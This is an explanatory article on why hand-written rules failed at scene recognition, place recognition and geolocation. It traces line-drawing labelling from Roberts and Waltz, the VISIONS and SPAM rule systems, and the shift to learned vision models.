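# Why hand-written rules fail at recognising scenes and places, and how learned vision models replaced them

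## What it takes to recognise a scene or a place

One long-standing aim of computer vision, the branch of computing that builds programs to interpret images, is to work out from a single photograph what sort of place it shows, or where that place is. People can tell a kitchen from an office almost at once, and a well-travelled person can often tell a street in Portugal from one in Brazil without being able to say how. From the 1960s to the 1980s, researchers tried to write down the rules behind such judgments so that a computer could apply them. Programs that learn from example pictures have since replaced those rules almost everywhere.

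### Three tasks and how researchers score them

Scene recognition means naming the kind of place a picture shows. A program should label a photograph of a worktop, a hob and some hanging pans "kitchen", choosing from a list of categories that people drew up beforehand. In *Deep Learning for Scene Classification*, Zeng, Liao and colleagues (2021) give beach, kitchen and bakery as typical categories, and describe the evidence for choosing one as the objects in the picture, their surroundings and their layout.

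Programs are usually scored by accuracy, the share of test pictures for which the program's first choice matches the label a person gave. Some labels are so similar that confusing them is hardly a mistake, so researchers often also report top-5 accuracy, which counts a picture as correct if the right label is among the program's five best guesses. *When CNNs Meet Random RNNs* (2020) gives the ambiguity of scene categories as its reason for reporting this score. An accuracy figure also means little unless the reader knows how many categories there were. Zeng and colleagues describe one picture collection with 15 categories, where a random guess is right about 7% of the time, and another with 397, where it is right about 0.25% of the time.

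Visual place recognition means deciding whether a picture shows the same physical spot as a stored picture. Suppose a delivery robot drives down a street in June and stores a photograph every few metres. In December it takes a new photograph, called the query, and the program has to find the stored one that shows the same stretch of street. Garg, Fischer and Milford (2021), in *Where is your place, Visual Place Recognition?*, stress that the task covers any ordinary place, whereas landmark recognition deals with places that have proper names. Robots need place recognition where satellite positioning fails, which according to Schubert, Neubert and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Place Recognition*, includes caves, building interiors and streets between tall buildings.

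The common score here is recall at 1. The program ranks all stored pictures by their similarity to the query, and the score is the share of queries for which the top-ranked picture is correct. The general form allows K attempts:

Recall@K = (queries with at least one correct picture among the K most similar) ÷ (all queries)

Testing place recognition requires a definition of a correct match. In *What Should Visual Place Recognition Be Invariant To?*, Kim, Jung and Kim (2026) accept a stored picture on several street collections if the camera stood within 25 metres of the query's position. This rule is convenient but slightly odd, because two photographs taken in opposite directions from the same doorstep are zero metres apart and have nothing visible in common. Garg and colleagues, and later Schubert and colleagues, therefore define the task by visual overlap. Under their definition, two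 pictures show the same place if some of the same things are in view, so a camera can also recognise a church from across a valley. Schubert and colleagues also point out that recall presupposes that every query has a match in the store, so it cannot measure whether a program can tell that a place is new to it.

Image geolocation means estimating where on Earth someone took a picture, using only its pixels. The program outputs a pair of coordinates, and its score is the share of guesses that fall within a given distance of the true location. *X Marks the Spot* (Wei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) uses the customary distances of 1, 25, 200, 750 and 2,500 kilometres, which *GeoSearch* (2026) labels street, city, region, country and continent. These labels are approximate, and a guess can pass at the country level even if it is in the wrong country. For a photograph taken in Lisbon, a guess of Porto,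 about 275 kilometres away, fails at the region level but passes at the country level. A guess of Madrid, about 500 kilometres away in Spain, also passes at the country level.

Scene recognition, place recognition and geolocation can require different answers about the same two photographs. If the photographs show kitchens in two different flats, a scene recogniser should label both as kitchens, while a place recogniser must treat them as different places. A geolocation system must estimate where each flat is. The flats might be next door to each other or on different continents, and the only visible clue might be the shape of a wall socket.

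### What the program receives

A digital photograph is a grid of numbers. *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers*, a Stanford lecture (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2026), uses the example of a picture 800 pixels by 600, where each pixel has three whole numbers from 0 to 255 for the strength of red, green and blue. That comes to 1,440,000 numbers. None of them is labelled "stove" or "edge of table", and nothing marks where one object stops and the next begins.

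The numbers are also poor witnesses to what is in front of the camera. The vision-science chapter *Seeing* gives a simplified formula for the brightness recorded at a point x:

I(x) = E(x) × R(x)

Here E is the light falling on the surface and R is the fraction of it that the surface reflects. Only R is a property of the surface. If the light has strength 200 on some scale and a white wall reflects 0.8 of it, the camera records 160. In a shadow that halves the light, the same wall gives 80. A grey cupboard door that reflects 0.4 also gives 80 in full light. No program can tell the shaded wall from the fully lit door by that number alone. It has to use the surrounding pixel values, each of which is also a product of E and R.

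Light is only one source of change. When the camera moves, all the pixels change, as Li and colleagues remark, because every point of the room lands somewhere else in the grid. A person standing at the sink blocks it from view. A different camera has its own lens, colour balance and noise. Schubert and colleagues describe many more changes that happen outdoors, including moving shadows, night, fog, snow, pedestrians, roadworks, demolished buildings and even earthquakes. The viewpoint may also shift from one side of the street to the other, or from the ground to the air. A person would say the place had stayed the same in all of these cases except the demolitions and the earthquakes.

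It helps that changes in viewpoint can be roughly ranked by size, since one can measure how far a camera moved and turned. Garg and colleagues argue that no such scale exists for changes in appearance. They note that a photograph taken in the morning can be easier to match with a well-lit one taken at night than with one taken at noon, when shadows fall across much of the picture.

In practice, nobody compares two pictures by adding up the differences between their pixel values, although that is the obvious first idea. Li and colleagues show why with a portrait and three altered copies: one with parts covered, one shifted by a single pixel and one with a colour tint. To a person, the shifted copy is the same picture and the covered one plainly is not, yet the sum of differences from the original is the same for all three.

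### One place with many appearances, many places with one

Two difficulties follow, and they pull in opposite directions.

Within-class variation is the difference among things that share a name. *Knowledge Guided Disambiguation for Large-Scale Scene Classification with Multi-Resolution CNNs* (2016) gives kitchens as an example. A boat's galley, a steel restaurant kitchen and a farmhouse kitchen with a wood-fired range have little in common at the pixel level. Zeng and colleagues attribute the variation partly to the scenes themselves, which differ in their objects, backgrounds and human activities, and partly to how the picture was taken. In visual place recognition, each "class" is a single place, and the variation is how that place changes over time, such as between June and December.

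In perceptual aliasing, the reverse problem, different places look alike to the system. Garg and colleagues give the examples of office corridors and stretches of highway or natural vegetation. They add that two distinct places can resemble each other more closely than one place resembles itself under other conditions. Kim and colleagues explain how this misleads a program. If the query is a night photograph and the store holds both day and night pictures, a night picture of the wrong street may rank above the day picture of the right one, because darkness and lamplight count towards the similarity. Scene recognition has a similar problem. Zeng and colleagues give the example of archives, bookstores and libraries, which all consist of shelves in rows. In geolocation, distance is a weak guide to visual similarity. Wei and colleagues observe that a pine forest in Canada looks like one in Siberia,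 while a city block looks nothing like the farmland a few kilometres away.

A program that tolerates more variation in how a scene or place looks tends to be worse at telling similar ones apart, and vice versa. *Semantic-Aware Scene Recognition* (2019) describes a conflict between keeping descriptions stable within a category and keeping them distinct between categories. A program that ignores colour copes better with autumn leaves, but it can't use colour to distinguish a street of red brick from a street of grey stone. If it attends to fine detail, it can tell two corridors apart by a notice on the wall, but this fails once the notice is removed.

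Some mistakes come from the photograph or its label rather than the program. A better program might tell two similar corridors apart by a small detail, but a photograph of open ocean may contain nothing that shows where it was taken. *GeoRanker* (2025) reports that pictures placed to within a kilometre often show landmark buildings, while those misplaced by thousands of kilometres typically show things like open sea or grassland. Zeng and colleagues point out that labelling scenes by category is subjective and that one picture may fit several categories. A studio flat with a hob beside the bed is both a kitchen and a bedroom, so a program that answers "bedroom" when the label is "kitchen" is marked wrong even though its answer is reasonable.

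### "Is this a kitchen?" written two ways

An explicit rule is a condition and a conclusion that a person writes in terms a person can read and check. For kitchens one might begin with this:

> If the picture contains a stove and a sink, and a worktop adjoins one of them, then the picture shows a kitchen.

Anyone can inspect this rule and quickly find counterexamples. A photograph taken from the stove towards the breakfast table shows a kitchen but no stove. A showroom may satisfy every clause even though nobody has ever cooked there. In both cases the condition itself is at fault, and adding clauses and exceptions can repair it, at least for a while.

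A computer cannot look up "the picture contains a stove" in 1,440,000 numbers, so someone also has to write a procedure that finds stoves. It might search for a box-shaped region with four dark discs on its upper surface. But "dark" needs a brightness threshold, and such thresholds are unreliable, as the shaded wall and sunlit cupboard showed. The discs also look like ellipses unless the camera is directly above them, and a saucepan may cover one. The procedure can therefore fail even when the condition is sound. Suppose the procedures for finding stoves, sinks and worktops each succeed in nine kitchen photographs out of ten, and their failures are unrelated. All three then succeed in about 73 photographs out of a hundred (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), and a poor condition would add further errors. Li and colleagues point out that a programmer can write out the steps for sorting a list of numbers, but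 that there is no obvious way to do so for recognising a cat. Extending rules to cover the visible world proved even harder.

A learned model is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers that a fitting procedure sets from examples. Deep Learning with Python's *What is deep learning* describes the change as a reversal: in ordinary programming a person supplies the rules and the computer produces answers, while in machine learning a person supplies data with the answers and the computer produces the rules. For the kitchen task, someone collects many photographs and marks each one "kitchen" or "not kitchen". The simplest possible model then multiplies every number x in the picture by a weight w and adds up the results, with a constant b at the end:

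score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

If the score is above zero, the output is "kitchen". The weights start out arbitrary, and the fitting procedure adjusts them so that the scores match the marks better.

Li and colleagues work through such a sum for a toy picture of four pixels with the values 56, 231, 24 and 2. The weights for "cat" are 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0 and the constant is 1.1, giving a score of −96.8. A different set of weights gives "dog" 437.9. The program therefore scores dog above cat, and if the picture shows a cat, the weights have to change. For a full-sized photograph, the same sum has 1,440,000 weights for "kitchen" alone. A single weighted sum of pixels is far too crude for real kitchens, so working models pass the numbers through many layers of such sums with other operations in between, but nobody writes a rule about stoves into these models either.

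A learned model has a rule, and one can print every weight in it. But the weights apply to pixel values, so no one can read them and spot a flaw as they could with a hand-written rule that identifies kitchens by their stoves, which showrooms have too. If most of the kitchens in the collection happened to have warm yellow lighting, the weights may amount to a test for yellow light, and the printout will not make that plain. The hand-written rule is easier to check, although by less than it first appears, because the program can misdescribe the picture. It can report "kitchen, because there is a stove" after mistaking a chest of drawers for a stove. That is why it chose "kitchen", even though the picture contains no stove. Still, a person can compare the report with the photograph and see at once which part went wrong.

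The central question in sixty years of work on scenes and places is what people gained and lost when they stopped writing the rules themselves. They no longer have to foresee every kitchen. The loss is harder to identify, partly because some recent models can take a picture and reply in sentences. If a model is asked why it placed a photograph in Portugal, its reply may mention the tiles on a house front. Looking at the photograph can show whether the tiles are there, but not whether they affected the answer.

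## Rules that could interpret line drawings, 1963–1975

Hand-written rules worked best on children's blocks. A block has flat faces and straight edges, so a drawing of a few lines shows nearly everything about its shape. Researchers in the 1960s hoped to start with blocks and move on to cups, tools and rooms.

### Blocks, a summer plan and a guess about corners

*Machine perception of three-dimensional solids*, Roberts's 1963 doctoral thesis at MIT, set the pattern for the next twenty years. Roberts used two programs, which Havens and Mackworth described in *Representing Knowledge of the Visual World* (1983). The first turned a photograph into a line drawing by finding and following sharp changes in brightness. The second tried to explain the drawing as a collection of cubes, wedges and hexagonal prisms, which it could resize, move, turn and glue together. It looked for a pattern of lines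 that suggested one of these solids, fitted the solid to the lines by measurement, and predicted where its other edges should appear. If the prediction matched, the program deleted that part of the drawing and repeated the process on the rest.

Three years later, MIT planned a broader system. In *The Summer Vision Project*, dated 7 July 1966, Papert (1966) assigned the laboratory's summer workers to build "a significant part of a visual system". By the end of July, it was to handle non-overlapping balls, bricks and cylinders on a plain background, with each face a uniform colour or texture. In August, it was to handle cigarette packets with writing on them, then tools and cups. The program would divide a picture into likely objects, likely background and "chaos", describe each region, and name the objects by matching them with a stored vocabulary.

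The plan relied on explicit rules, each pairing a pattern with an action. The pattern might be Papert's description of the side of a cylinder as a region bounded by a straight line, a convex curve, another straight line and a concave curve, with opposite sides parallel. This is a good rule because the side of a cylinder looks like that from most angles. The memo has no such description of a cup. Six years later, Waltz (1972) still listed furniture, tools and household articles as future work in *Generating Semantic Descriptions From Drawings of Scenes With Shadows*.

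Adolfo Guzmán, one of the people Papert had assigned to object identification, took on the narrower problem of counting the objects in a line drawing. His program collected evidence that neighbouring regions belonged to the same body. At a fork, where three lines meet like a Y, it linked each pair of regions. At an arrow, where a shaft runs between two barbs, it linked the regions on either side of the shaft. In a drawing of a cube, the central fork links every pair of visible faces once, and the three arrows on the outline link every pair again. Because each pair has two links, the program reports one body.

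In *Lecture 7*, an MIT class on this period, Winston shows how Guzmán arrived at his threshold. Joining regions that shared a single link turned a drawing of two blocks into one object, while requiring two links left one face on its own. Guzmán then merged regions with two links, counted the links between the merged groups, and merged again, which gave the right answer for that drawing. The method worked as often as it did because corners with three faces usually appear in drawings as forks or arrows. But Waltz reports that the program failed badly on objects with holes and was worthless on scenes with shadows. It also divided any drawing into bodies, even drawings of impossible objects.

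### Four labels and eighteen junctions

In 1971 David Huffman in the United States and Max Clowes in Britain published a stricter scheme, which classified each line by the kind of physical edge it represented. Guzmán's program had only checked whether a line linked two regions.

A plus sign marks a convex edge with both faces in view, such as the near edge of a box. A minus sign marks a concave edge, such as the line where a wall meets the floor. An arrowhead marks a boundary, where an object hides what is behind it and only one of the two faces at the edge is visible. The arrowhead points so that someone walking in its direction would have the object on their right. It can point either way along the line, so the three kinds of edge give four labels. A line must keep the same label from end to end.

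Lines meet in four types of junction. An L has two lines. The other types have three: in a fork every angle is under 180 degrees, in an arrow one angle is larger than that, and in a T two of the lines form a straight crossbar. If every line could take any label, an L would have 4 × 4 labellings and each of the others 4 × 4 × 4. Winston's catalogue contains far fewer:

| Junction | Conceivable labellings | Possible labellings |
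|---|---|---|
| L | 16 | 6 |
| Fork | 64 | 5 |
| Arrow | 64 | 3 |
| T | 64 | 4 |
| Total | 208 | 18 |

The possible labellings depend on the type of junction. A fork can have three pluses, three minuses, or a minus on any one line and boundaries on the other two. An arrow can have a plus shaft with either boundary or minus barbs, or a minus shaft with plus barbs. An L always has at least one boundary line. In a T, the crossbar is the boundary of a nearer object, and the stem, which disappears behind that object, can have any label.

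Winston derives the catalogue by imagining three planes that cross at a point and divide space into eight parts. Filling some of the parts with solid material makes a corner, which an observer can view from any empty part. Filling one part makes the outer corner of a brick, which appears as a fork with three pluses, an arrow with boundary barbs or an L with two boundaries, depending on where the observer stands. Filling seven makes the inside corner of a room, which is visible only from the remaining empty part and appears as a fork with three minuses. Filling three or five parts makes the remaining corners, while filling two, four or six makes corners with more than three faces, which the scheme excludes. Ts arise where one object partly hides another, so they are not corners.

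Waltz credits Huffman and Clowes with 12 labellings, while the table lists 18. The table's count also comes to 12 if you leave out the four Ts and count the three rotations of the mixed fork as one.

The catalogue holds only when all faces are flat, exactly three meet at each corner, and there are no shadows or cracks. The viewpoint must also be ordinary, meaning that a small movement of the eye would not change the type of any junction.

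### A cube, junction by junction

A drawing of a cube seen from slightly above has nine lines and seven junctions. The three visible faces meet at a fork in the middle, and three arrows alternate with three Ls around the outline. Each line from the fork is the shaft of one of the arrows. If each line could take any of the four labels, the drawing could be labelled in 4⁹, or 262,144, ways.

The fork has five possible labellings. Each of its lines is also the shaft of an arrow, and a shaft can only be plus or minus. This rules out the three labellings that contain boundaries and leaves three pluses or three minuses.

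If all three lines of the fork were minus, every line of the outline would be plus, because the only arrow with a minus shaft has plus barbs. Each L would then have two plus lines, and the catalogue contains no such L. The fork must therefore have three pluses.

If an arrow's shaft is plus, its barbs are either both boundaries or both minus. Each L joins a barb of one arrow to a barb of another. No L can have two minus lines, so at most one of the three arrows can have minus barbs.

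That leaves four labellings, all correct readings of the drawing. If none of the arrows has minus barbs, the cube is floating. If the bottom arrow has them, the cube is standing on a floor. If one of the upper arrows has them, the cube is stuck to a wall behind it, on the left or right. Winston usually begins by assuming that the object is floating, which makes the whole outline a boundary and leaves one labelling.

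The same procedure can reject a drawing. When Winston labels a block shaped like baseball's home plate, the last junction is an L with both lines marked plus, so no solid with three-faced corners matches the drawing. However, a drawing can have a consistent labelling and still show an object that is impossible to build.

### Waltz adds shadows and finds fewer answers

Waltz, also a doctoral student at MIT, wanted rules for blocks standing on a table under a lamp. He added one label for cracks between touching blocks and two for shadow edges, since either side of the edge may be the dark one. With seven labels in total, the two lines of an L can be labelled in 49 ways, but only nine of these can occur. For instance, if one line of an L is a shadow edge, the other must be too.

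Waltz then divided the labels more finely, to record which objects would separate at an edge and whether the surface on each side was lit, in a cast shadow or facing away from the light. This gave 57 labels for a line, and 57³, or 185,193, conceivable labellings for a junction of three lines. Physics excludes nearly all of them. For example, light that reaches one side of a concave edge must also reach the other. His whole catalogue, which also covered junctions of four or five lines, had 505 labellings for three-faced corners, shadows and partly hidden edges, or 3,256 once he included the lighting.

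There were too many combinations of labellings to work through by hand, and searching them systematically was hopeless too. A colleague's search program, which used a much smaller catalogue of labellings, had already needed huge amounts of memory for the simplest scenes. Waltz therefore wrote a filter to reduce the possibilities before he searched. The filter gives each junction its full list of labellings and compares neighbouring junctions. For example, if a labelling at one end of a line makes that line a shadow, and no labelling left at the other end does so, the filter deletes that labelling. The deletion may leave a labelling at a neighbouring junction without a match, so the filter checks there as well, and it continues until it can delete nothing more. The process must end because the lists only get shorter, and the result does not depend on where it starts.

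Waltz was amazed that the filter often left nothing to search. In the first few scenes he tried, it found a unique label for every line. In more complicated scenes it left a few lines undecided, some of which Waltz could not decide himself. The running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of lines.

The finer labels were essential to this. A worked example from the University of Texas uses the basic four labels to filter a drawing with five arrows, four Ls, two forks and a T. These junctions allow 3⁵ × 6⁴ × 5² × 4, or 31,492,800, combinations of catalogue entries. Filtering reduces these to 288, still far from one answer. With Waltz's labels, neighbouring junctions must match on the light, on which objects can be separated and on the shape of the edge, so far fewer pairs are compatible. He had spent a long time trying to condense his catalogue, and concluded that "one should not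 be afraid of semi-infinities", since a large table of simple facts could replace a clever inference.

### Why these rules held

Such a table is only safe if it is complete, and Waltz's predecessors could show that theirs was. Their rules are theorems about projection, the way solid shapes appear on a flat picture. The 18 labellings follow from assuming flat faces, three-faced corners and an ordinary viewpoint, so no new block that meets these conditions can contradict them. Elimination works because every line must have one of four labels, so when three are impossible, the fourth must be right. No theorem supports the rule that a kitchen has a stove and a sink, so the next photograph may contradict it. Guzmán's links fall between the two, because they rest on geometry but treat a common case as the only one.

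Winston draws a shape that anyone could build from wood, but the catalogue rejects it because one of its corners has four faces, which the theorem's conditions exclude. A rejection therefore doesn't show whether a shape is impossible or just has a corner the catalogue doesn't cover.

### What photographs did to them

Photographs often violate these conditions. Programs find lines by detecting steps in brightness, but two faces of a block can easily appear almost equally bright. Suppose a program therefore misses the line between the two side faces of the cube. The central fork becomes an L, and every L needs a boundary. But its two remaining lines are arrow shafts, which cannot be boundaries, so the drawing of an ordinary cube has no valid labelling.

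Waltz met this problem and several like it. The line finder at his laboratory missed short lines and so merged junctions that should have been separate. It also treated edges that were nearly in line as if they were exactly in line. He added labellings for the most common faults, but covering every possible missing line would have made the catalogue unmanageably large. His program usually reported failure when more than a few lines were missing. Worse, it could sometimes find a consistent labelling of a faulty drawing and report no error. When one junction was bad, the program might identify a good one as the fault, depending on the order in which it visited them.

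Better line finders could reduce these faults, but the rules would still not cover trees or kitchens. Huffman could list every kind of corner because the eight parts of space around it can be filled in only a limited number of ways. Nobody can list the shapes of trees like that, and a room is a kitchen mostly because of what people do in it, which geometry does not determine.

Havens and Mackworth, computer scientists at the University of British Columbia, named seven limits of Waltz's method and its successors in 1983. Four concern what such a system can express:

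- It can attach labels only to the smallest parts of a scene, such as lines. Anything larger has to be packed into those labels, whose number grows exponentially with the complexity of the subject.
- Its rules relate close neighbours only, so they cannot describe how a whole scene fits together.
- It lists every label separately, even when many of them mean nearly the same thing.
- Someone has to write a program that works out all possible arrangements in advance.

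The other three concern how the system finds its answer. It goes from simple image cues to complex objects in a single step, it uses no knowledge of the subject to guide its search, and it needs the picture to be correctly divided into parts before it can start. This last condition may be the hardest to meet for photographs, because finding the parts often requires some idea of what they are.

Their own program, Mapsee2, replaced the flat list of labels with a hierarchy in which roads, bridges and towns make up road systems, and these belong to larger areas of land. It interpreted a hand-drawn map of the Vancouver area that used small peaks for mountains and squiggles for towns. The authors had adapted some features of the map to symbols the program could interpret. A related program, Missee, worked on an aerial photograph of Ashcroft, British Columbia, but also needed a sketch of the river,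 bridge, roads and mountains drawn on top.

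## Rule systems for photographs of houses, roads and airports, 1975–1990

Line labelling needed a correct drawing, and Missee needed a sketch on top of its aerial photograph. From the mid-1970s, several groups tried to interpret photographs without such help. They expected the first division of a picture into parts to contain many errors, and hoped that rules about the subject would make up for them. For instance, if roads usually have painted lines, a program can follow a line to recover a stretch of road it missed.

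In 1980, Yuichi Ohta of Kyoto University finished an analyser for colour photographs of outdoor scenes. It gave the largest regions rough labels, such as sky, tree or building, and then used rules to work out the detail. Two American systems extended the idea. VISIONS, at the University of Massachusetts, interpreted ground-level photographs of houses and roads, and SPAM, at Carnegie Mellon University, interpreted aerial photographs of airports.

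### Regions, lines and first guesses

Allen Hanson and Edward Riseman published the outline of VISIONS in 1978. In *The Schema System* (1989), Draper, Collins and colleagues described a version that worked on colour photographs of 256 by 256 pixels.

The system began by dividing the photograph into regions of similar colour. A program counted how many pixels in each small block of the picture had each value of red, green and blue. Peaks in these counts marked the common values, and the program grouped neighbouring pixels from the same peak into a region. It then combined the results for the three colours and merged regions it had split too finely. A separate program looked for edges and joined two into a longer line if their ends were close and their directions and contrasts were similar.

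Neither program used any knowledge of roads or houses. From one road photograph they produced 427 regions and 5,070 lines, and about four fifths of the lines were less than five pixels long. The region program broke the road into pieces where the road passed into shadow. It also split the painted centre line in two and lost it altogether in the shade. The line program did better with the centre line and found strong parallel lines along the paint.

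Hanson (1987), in *Representation and Control in the Interpretation of Complex Scenes*, argues that no adjustment could fix such faults. A setting that splits one part of a picture into too many regions may merge too many in another part. There is also no single correct division, because the right parts depend on the purpose. A program that counts houses needs the front of a house as one part, while a program that looks for windows needs it divided into a dozen.

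The system then measured the colour, texture, shape, size and position of each region. It based texture partly on the number of short lines inside the region, which is high for leaves and low for tarmac. To make first guesses from these measurements, the builders marked regions by hand in training photographs and recorded the usual values for grass, sky, road and so on. According to VisionBib's annotated bibliography, *13.6.3 University of Massachusetts VISIONS System*, an earlier version gave a value a score of 1 if it was within the usual range and 0 if it was well outside, with the score falling in a straight line between the two. The builders wrote the rules that used these scores, but took the numbers in the rules from the training photographs.

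### One schema for each kind of object

The system stored its rules in schemas, small programs that each looked for one kind of object, such as a road, a roof or a tree trunk. A schema specified what counted as evidence for the object, in what order to look for it, and how much confidence to give each combination of evidence. The system covered about 15 kinds of object for road scenes and 15 for house scenes.

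Schemas called general tools, such as one that finds pairs of parallel lines, and set their parameters instead of working on pixels directly. This let the designers write down what they knew about the tools as well as the objects. For example, they knew that the region program was poor at thin objects, so they had the schema for painted lines use the line program too. CONDOR, which Thomas Strat and Martin Fischler built at SRI International around 1990 for natural outdoor scenes, made this kind of knowledge explicit by giving each procedure conditions for its use, such as a clear sky or a level camera.

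The schemas exchanged results through a blackboard, a shared store that any of them could read and write. Each entry recorded the kind of object, the part of the picture it covered, its own parts and a level of confidence. Recognising a road shoulder required this sharing because a shoulder in New England is usually a strip of dirt or gravel with no definite shape, so its appearance alone is weak evidence. The shoulder schema searched the blackboard for a road next to the strip. If the road's confidence was high enough and the strip had the right colour and texture, the strip got a high confidence too. If the colour or texture was plainly wrong, the strip's confidence stayed near the bottom of the scale, even beside a road.

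The scale had five steps: no evidence, slim evidence, partial support, belief and strong belief. Only their order had meaning, and Draper and colleagues say they chose the number of steps arbitrarily. They decided against using probabilities because many of their measurements depended on one another, and nobody had worked out how strongly.

Sometimes two schemas labelled the same part of the picture differently, both with a confidence of at least "belief". The designers could write a special test for confusions they had foreseen, such as between a tree trunk and a telephone pole. Otherwise the system kept the label with the higher confidence. If the confidences were equal, it compared colour and texture again, which Draper and colleagues admit was a weak method.

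### From pixels to a painted line

The schema for painted road lines assumed a driver's view of the road. From there, a line looks like a narrow yellow or white ribbon with parallel edges and little texture. The schema searched for one as follows:

1. Take the long, high-contrast lines in the picture. Discard any that are horizontal or lie in the top third, which the schema assumed to be above the horizon.
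2. Extend each remaining line with shorter or fainter ones that continue it, to make a chain that can follow a gentle bend.
3. Pair up chains that run parallel to each other.
4. Find a region between the two chains. If the region program did not produce one, create it from the pixels in between.
5. Check that the region is yellow or white and has little texture.
6. Extend the region for as long as the chains stay parallel, and propose it as a road line.

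A sharp bend has no long lines to start from, so the schema had a second strategy. It began with a region of the right colour and texture and looked for lines along its edges, even very short ones.

The evidence then determined the confidence:

| Confidence | Colour and texture match between paired chains | Position and direction | Supporting evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong belief | Required | Both right | Three of four |
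| Belief | Required | Both right | Two of four |
| Partial support | Not required | Both right | Two of four |
| Slim evidence | Not required | Both right | None required |

The four pieces of supporting evidence were the right colour, an acceptable texture, lines along the edges and a road nearby. A wrong colour or direction reduced confidence in a proposal to "no evidence", regardless of any supporting evidence.

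Suppose a white strip between two chains has the right position, direction and colour, and lines along its edges, but its texture is doubtful and the blackboard contains no road yet. The strip has two pieces of supporting evidence, so it reaches "belief". If the road schema then adds a road beside it, the strip rises to "strong belief".

This table also shows why probabilities would have been awkward to use. Colour and texture can count twice, once in the match between the chains and again as supporting evidence. The reasoning was also circular, because the road schema treated painted lines as evidence for a road, while the line schema treated a road as evidence for painted lines. Draper and colleagues concede that nothing prevented such schemas from raising and lowering each other's confidence indefinitely, although this never happened in their experiments.

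### Seven photographs

Draper and colleagues showed results for four photographs of roads around Amherst, Massachusetts, and three of houses. They shaded each picture according to its labels and judged the result by eye, without an overall score. Each interpretation took one or two hours, not counting the time needed to find the regions and lines.

In the road photographs, the system identified most of the objects for which it had schemas. In one case, colour and texture revealed only part of the road. The painted lines continued beyond that part, and the road schema used them to add the missing surface, as the builders had hoped.

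Another photograph contained a large barn. The system had no schema for barns and left most of that area unlabelled, which Draper and colleagues consider better than a wrong label. It also missed the painted line on the left of the road. The schema had found the correct strip, but the evidence fell short of "belief". The rules treated every painted line as optional, so the line on the right did not count as evidence for the one on the left. Draper and colleagues suggest a rule that a right-hand line requires a left-hand one. That would help with this photograph but could mislead the system on a road where one line has worn away.

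Telephone wires were harder still because they typically appeared as two parallel lines less than a pixel apart, and sometimes differed from the sky by fewer than five brightness levels out of 255. Searching the whole picture would have produced a huge number of false wires, so the wire schema had to use the sky and the telephone poles to narrow the search.

The results for houses came from a version two years older, which relied mainly on regions. When the region program divided windows and shutters wrongly, the schemas had difficulty recovering.

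Seven photographs are too few to show how well the rules would work elsewhere, and the builders had tuned the confidence rules by trial and error. They had also restricted each object to one viewpoint and one scale. Rodney Brooks had worked on the viewpoint problem in ACRONYM, a Stanford system he described in 1981. It stored three-dimensional models whose dimensions could vary within limits, and worked out algebraically how they might look in a picture. Brooks used it to find aircraft in aerial photographs.

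The Schema System started each run with a schema for the expected scene already active, so it did not recognise scenes in the sense of choosing between "road" and "house". A general schema for outdoor scenes was possible, but in 1989 the builders had not yet combined their rules for roads with those for houses.

### An airport from above

Aerial photographs avoid some of these difficulties. Given the camera's position and angle, a program can convert pixels into metres on the ground, so a rule about the width of a road works at any scale. Working in Japan, Makoto Nagao and Takashi Matsuyama had interpreted complex aerial photographs by 1980. Draper and colleagues call this arguably the first real success with natural scenes of that complexity.

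Another advantage of airports is that engineers design them to published guidelines. McKeown, Harvey and McDermott (1985) presented SPAM in *Rule-Based Interpretation of Aerial Imagery*. SPAM combined map data with rules about airports. McKeown and Harvey (1987) explained in *Automatic Knowledge Acquisition for Aerial Image Interpretation* that most of the layout rules came from books on airport design. Unlike the catalogue of corners for line drawings, these rules are not guaranteed by a theorem, but there is a reason for them to hold at airports the programmers had never seen: aircraft need a paved route from the terminal to the runway.

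McKeown and Harvey criticise VISIONS for relying on colour. The range of blue values that identifies sky depends on the camera and the scene. If the photograph is converted to black and white, the layout stays the same, but the program can no longer find the sky and the grass, so it cannot use the rule that sky is above grass. The criticism is reasonable, although VISIONS also used geometry, as its schema for painted lines shows. For SPAM, McKeown and Harvey preferred rules about shapes, sizes and distances.

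McKeown and Harvey divide SPAM's work into four phases, while Draper and colleagues count five.

The first phase gives each region a list of possible labels, based on that region's properties alone. Under one rule, a long, straight region between 50 and 80 metres wide may be a runway. Roads and taxiways are also long and thin, but roads, unlike runways, can curve. A region can keep several labels at this stage.

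The next phase compares labels in pairs. Runways should meet taxiways, taxiways should point towards the tarmac, terminal buildings should adjoin a parking apron, and hangars should be close to one. If two labels pass such a test, the system raises its confidence in both. The builders deliberately kept the tests small, because a single rule that required a runway, a taxiway and the tarmac in the right arrangement would fail whenever the segmentation missed one of them. With separate tests, the system can still become more confident about the runway and the taxiway when the tarmac is missing.

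SPAM then groups labels that support one another into functional areas, which are parts of an airport with a common purpose. A runway area can contain taxiways, grass and tarmac, and a terminal area can contain roads, car parks and parking aprons. An area can also prompt a search for missing parts. For example, once SPAM has grouped several runways and taxiways into a runway area, it looks for grass between them. A single possible runway cannot start such a search, because the number of guesses would grow too quickly.

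Finally, SPAM combines functional areas into a model of the whole airport and settles the remaining conflicts. If a region could be either a hangar or a car park, the program can compare two photographs taken from different positions to measure the region's height, because only a hangar would stand above the ground.

### How well the airport rules worked

SPAM had more than 300 rules in 1985, according to VisionBib's *24.6 CMU MAPS Image Database System*. The hand-written version had grown to 513 rules by 1987, and SPAM had over 600 by 1993, according to Harvey and Tambe's *Experiments in Knowledge Refinement for a Large Rule-Based System* (1993).

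McKeown and Harvey report figures for Moffett Field, an airfield in California. After the first phase, 61 of 67 regions had the correct label among their possible labels, but those 61 regions had an average of 6.7 possible labels each, out of nine in the system. A program that gave every region all nine labels would have included the correct one every time. SPAM narrowed runways down to three labels, but it left all nine open for car parks. It also ruled out the correct label for four of the nine hangars. Shape and size alone therefore did little to narrow down the labels, and the rules about pairs of regions had to do most of the narrowing.

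Those rules left many errors too. Harvey and Tambe counted the labels in SPAM's hangar areas at four airports, before the final phase had resolved any conflicts:

| Airport | Correct labels | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Moffett Field | 19 | 111 |
| Washington National | 42 | 209 |
| San Francisco | 46 | 235 |
| Dulles | 136 | 576 |

Fewer than one in five of these labels were correct. Harvey and Tambe tried to improve the accuracy by adjusting the rules about distance. An expert marked the pairs of objects that should support each other, and a program searched for the distance limits that best reproduced the expert's choices. For hangars and access roads, the limit for a good match fell from 100 metres to 59.

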